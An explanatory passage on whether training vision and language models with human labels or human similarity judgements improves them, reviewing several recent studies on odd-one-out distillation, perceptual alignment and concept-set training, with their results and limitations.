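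A network can classify photographs accurately without relying on the same parts of them as people do. Fel and colleagues compared 84 networks and found that beyond a certain level of accuracy, the more accurate networks agreed less with people. ConvNext classified 85.8% of the photographs correctly and BagNet33 only 63%, yet both agreed with people's maps of the important parts about 22% as well as people agreed with one another. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found a similar pattern using a different measure of human perception. Larger networks and longer training raised accuracy but made the networks less like people on that measure.

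One explanation is that accurate networks have learned useful features that people overlook. Fel and colleagues consider it at least as likely that these networks rely on shortcuts in ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet can't show which explanation is right, because a shortcut that works in the training photographs will usually work in the test photographs too.

### Matching people's sense of similarity

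In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested their networks on data that differed from the training data. They started with a public collection of 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, who had chosen the odd one out from sets of three pictures. The pictures showed 1,854 objects. People disagree about many of these sets, so even an ideal model could predict only about 67% of the answers, while guessing would get 33%.

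The researchers extended these answers to a much larger set of photographs in three steps:

1. They took a large image model and adjusted its internal description of each picture, x, to Wx + b. They chose W and b so that similarities between the adjusted descriptions would predict people's answers. This raised the model's accuracy on the odd-one-out task from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. They used the adjusted model as a teacher. It grouped the ImageNet photographs into clusters and then answered odd-one-out questions about ten million sets of three, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
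3. They trained other image networks to reproduce the teacher's answers.

Two details limited the damage faulty answers could do. If people were split 50, 30 and 20 percent among the three pictures, the teacher learned those proportions, so training didn't push it toward certainty when people disagreed. Penalties also kept W close to a simple rescaling and the other networks close to their original weights, which helped them retain fine distinctions that the human answers didn't cover.

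Before this training, one network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, because they had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them closer to other animals. This kind of change should help when a network has to apply a category to something unfamiliar, and the tests agree:

- Given one labelled example of each category, the retrained networks were more accurate in 32 of 40 comparisons, which covered four networks and ten datasets. On one dataset of pets, a network's accuracy rose to 2.7 times its earlier value.
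- On four tests where the training and test photographs show different subtypes of the same category, every network improved.
- On a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong but people find easier, accuracy rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points.

None of these tests measures how well a network agrees with the people who picked the odd ones out, but most compare each network only with an earlier version of itself. The teacher was a strong model trained on a huge number of captioned images, so some of the gain may come from copying the teacher's other knowledge.

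The method could also spread a shared misconception. If people grouped whales with fish because of their shape, the teacher would learn to do the same and could repeat the mistake across many ImageNet photographs. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is full of flaws and that matching it perfectly may not be desirable.

### The same kind of label can help one task and harm another

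Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, also trained networks on human judgements of similarity, but of a different kind. People saw an original picture and two variations, and chose which variation looked more like the original. The three pictures had roughly the same subject but differed in pose, layout, colour or number of objects. The dataset includes only the sets on which all six to ten people agreed.

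If d₀ and d₁ are the network's distances from the original to the two variations, and people chose the first, training minimises

max(0, 0.05 − (d₁ − d₀))

The loss is zero once the variation people chose is closer than the other by at least 0.05. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.32, the gap is only 0.02, so the loss is 0.03 and training widens the gap. Once the gap reaches 0.05, matching people more closely doesn't reduce the loss.

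The researchers used 13,900 of these judgements, far fewer than the millions in the odd-one-out data, and compared several networks before and after training. The retrained versions counted objects more accurately in 35 of 36 comparisons and estimated distance from the camera better in 27 of 36. They also got better at finding a shop's picture of a garment from a customer's photograph. A combination of three networks put the right item first 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5%.

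These results are some of the best evidence for human labels, because the number of cars in a car park doesn't depend on what anyone finds similar. The people never labelled counts, but they presumably took number into account when they compared pictures, and the networks could learn from that.

The training didn't improve standard image classification, and it harmed performance on tasks where things that look alike can belong to different categories. It also lowered one network's scores on some tests of outlining objects. That network's original training had already included those datasets, so any further training might have had the same effect.

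Sundaram and colleagues repeated the experiment with other, equally large sets of judgements. Triplets built from ImageNet's categories made little difference to counting or to finding garments, so the gains didn't come simply from more training. Odd-one-out answers from the collection Muttenthaler and colleagues used worsened performance on both tasks.

There are two plausible reasons for the difference. First, someone choosing the odd one out from an aeroplane, an elephant and a football thinks about what the objects are, which helps with naming things but not with counting them. Second, Muttenthaler and colleagues extended the answers to millions of new sets and held the networks close to their original weights, while Sundaram and colleagues used 13,900 answers directly. Results from an earlier method also suggest that limiting how much the network changes matters. *Human-Aligned Image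 Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that reshaping a network only to fit human similarity judgements makes it worse at other tasks, whereas a version of the method that preserves local structure does not.

### Teaching a language model that several words would do

Language models normally learn to predict the exact next token, which is a word or part of one. If the next word in a text is "browse", the model gets no credit for expecting "search" or "visit", even if they would fit just as well. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Concept Training for Human-Aligned Language Models*, gave credit for the whole set of suitable words. Their training minimises

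(1 − λ) × (−log p(exact word)) + λ × (−log of the total probability of the words in the set)

Suppose the model gives "browse" a probability of 0.2, and "search" and "visit" 0.1 each. The loss for the exact word, "browse", is 1.61, while the loss for the set of all three words is 0.92. The set loss applies only to nouns, verbs and adjectives that are single tokens, which make up about 28% of the tokens in the text.

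A language model chose the words in each set, so this is a test of human-like concepts more than of human labels. One of the researchers' tests compared the models with people's similarity ratings for pairs of words or sentences. On four collections of these ratings, models trained with the sets agreed with people more than the original models did. Ordinary further training on the same text slightly reduced agreement.

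The models also became better at predicting the exact nouns, verbs and adjectives writers had used. With λ = 0.5, the largest model's accuracy on these words rose by almost 3 percentage points on text like its training data. The gains held when the researchers trained on one collection of web pages and tested on another. Smaller models gained more, perhaps because the largest model already represented word meanings well.

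The drawback shows up in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model does as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. With λ at 0.25 or 0.5, perplexity fell by more than five points on the nouns, verbs and adjectives but rose by up to one point over all tokens. The models must therefore have become worse at predicting the other 72% of tokens, such as "the" and "is".

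This pattern suggests that part of the gain may come from the extra weight the set loss gives to nouns, verbs and adjectives. A model may do better on these words simply because it predicts them more often. A fair control would give them the same extra weight but still require the exact word. Zhang and colleagues instead tried sets of randomly chosen words, which left the models worse than before training. This result shows that the content of the sets matters, but not how much of the gain comes from the extra weight.

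*Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, reports lower perplexity and better results on unfamiliar kinds of text, so the drawback may depend on how developers build and use the sets. Both approaches could also blur distinctions that matter. Many people use "poisonous" and "venomous" interchangeably, and training on a set containing both would reward a model for either word, even in a text where only one is correct.

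### When human labels help

Human labels help most clearly when the training data contain a misleading pattern that people would ignore. On the original bird photographs, where the backgrounds didn't change between training and testing, the same attributes made the bottlenecks less accurate than the standard network. The labels must also vary independently of the misleading pattern. Labels for wing colour did, because birds with black wings appeared against many backgrounds. Maps made by Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that species-wide labels for leg colour didn't stop networks from using the rest of the body.

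Human knowledge can also help more when examples are scarce, as the tests with one example per category show, but scarcity alone isn't enough. When Koh and colleagues trained on fewer bird photographs, the joint bottleneck did slightly better than the standard network, but the two stricter bottlenecks still did worse. The large saving in training data on knee x-rays is weaker evidence, because radiologists build the grade from the same features. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero, which could generate as many games as it needed, did better without human moves.

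Human labels can improve a network even when people often disagree about them. Muttenthaler and colleagues got better networks from odd-one-out judgements by using many answers and training on the degree of disagreement. But what people perceive has to be relevant to the task, and their agreement doesn't establish that. The unanimous judgements that improved counting made networks worse at fine distinctions, and dentists can agree that a diseased tooth looks healthy.

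Human labels have an obvious advantage when human judgement defines the task. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* reports that networks trained to match people's judgements of similarity are better at identifying, from brain activity, the picture a person is looking at. The gains in counting and judging distance show that labels can help with other tasks too, but those results need to be checked against something besides human opinion. A shopping site that finds similar-looking jackets succeeds if its customers agree that they look similar. But a medical tool that searches for similar-looking moles could match a dangerous mole with a harmless one, and people comparing the pictures might agree with the match.
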